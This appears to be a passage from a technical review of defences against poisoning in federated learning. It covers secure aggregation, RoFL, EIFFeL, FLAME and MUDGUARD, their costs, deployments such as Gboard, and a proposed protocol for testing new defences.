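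A common version uses random masks that cancel. Clients 1 and 6 agree on a random vector r, then client 1 adds r to its update (1, 0) and client 6 subtracts r from its update (−8, 0). Every other pair does the same with its own vector. Each message looks random, but adding them all removes the masks and gives the server the sum of the seven updates, (−3.5, 0.7). The server can't tell that one update was (−8, 0), so it can't compute the distances for Krum, sort the values for the median, or compare clients for FoolsGold.

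A limit on length is easier to enforce because each client can prove that it complies. In RoFL, which Burkhalter and others proposed in 2021, the client commits cryptographically to its update and sends a proof that the update is within the limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. If the limit is 1, the server rejects client 6's (−8, 0), and client 6 can send at most (−1, 0) backwards. Client 7's update passes because the proof doesn't cover its direction.

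EIFFeL (2022) extends the idea to other checks. According to *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), EIFFeL writes existing defences such as FLTrust as arithmetic that participants can carry out on hidden updates. FLTrust suits this approach because it compares each update with a reference from the server, so a client's result doesn't depend on other clients' hidden updates. Krum has no such reference, so a client can't prove that its update is close to others without information about those updates.

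To compare hidden updates, a federation needs several servers that don't share their data with each other. In FLAME, clients split each update into random-looking shares for two servers, which group the updates without either server having access to a full one. This protects the data only if the servers don't collude, and both must follow the protocol.

MUDGUARD allows for a minority of the servers and a majority of the clients to be malicious. The servers group clients by the similarity of their hidden updates, average each group separately, and return each average only to that group's members, so they never have to decide which group is honest. But a client with unusual data could end up in a small group and get little from the federation. If the filter puts one honest client in a group of attackers, the attackers can also recover that client's update by subtracting their own from the group's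 total, a leak that secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

MUDGUARD is also slower than plain federated learning and sends more data. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a round took 48 seconds and 5.9 GB of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 GB without protection. Wang and colleagues had already reduced MUDGUARD's figures from 95 seconds and 16.3 GB. Those savings, 49 and 64 per cent, are smaller than the ranges they claim overall, which start at 66 and 67 per cent. Institutions with good connections could perhaps manage almost 6 GB a round, but phones could not.

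Adding noise also protects privacy, but it makes filtering harder. When Li and colleagues added enough noise to meet a strict privacy standard (ε = 1), malicious clients making up 10 per cent of the total reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing under every rule. At a very loose standard (ε = 100), the noise made almost no difference.

### What operators use

Clipping, which Google adopted for privacy, is the best-documented measure in a large deployment. In 2023, Google researchers reported training Gboard's language models with differential privacy, which requires limiting the length of each phone's update and adding noise. This limit, called norm clipping, also caps an attacker's influence. They trained some of these models with secure aggregation as well, which hides individual updates from the server. If the phone does the clipping and the server can't see its update, a compromised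 phone can skip the clipping unless it has to prove the update's length.

Khan and colleagues name Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank as users of federated learning, but don't say which poisoning defences, if any, these three use. The rules researchers compare most often may not be the ones that protect real systems.

Han and colleagues argue that nearly all existing defences are impractical because they lower accuracy in every round, while attacks are rare. They have developed a defence that switches on only after the server detects an attack. This would avoid losing accuracy when there is no attack, but it depends on detection, and the attack on FLDetector shows how badly detection can fail.

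A site can also decide whether to use the finished model. In Xu's benchmark, each site compares the shared model with the one it trained alone, on patients neither has seen, and adopts the shared model only if it is better by a statistically safe margin. With 5,000 test observations per site, sites adopted 65 to 72 per cent of the models, and none of those was harmful on the population the test was meant to represent. With 500, they adopted almost none. Small hospitals, which would benefit most from a shared model, may therefore have too few patients to show that it is safe.

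### A credible test

The failures above suggest a fairly short protocol for testing a new defence:

1. Start from a particular kind of federation. State how many clients it has, how many the server samples, and how an attacker could gain control of some of them. Choose the number of attackers to match.
2. Use data that already belong to separate people or institutions, and include a task harder than MNIST. For an artificial split, publish the method and its settings.
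3. Train with the algorithm that the federation would really use, and tune it before adding attackers. Include a plain average and a simple length limit for comparison.
4. Try several strong attacks and at least one that exploits the new defence. Tune the strength of each attack separately for every rule, including the plain average, and report the worst result.
5. Run the defence without attackers, and with f̂ set too low and too high. In a small federation, also repeat the training without the attackers' clients, as Malkani did, to separate the effect of poisoning from that of missing data.
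6. Repeat each run with different random seeds. Report accuracy for each client and each class at the end of training, along with the shares of honest and malicious updates that the filter admitted.
7. State whether the defence works with secure aggregation, and measure the extra time and traffic per round.
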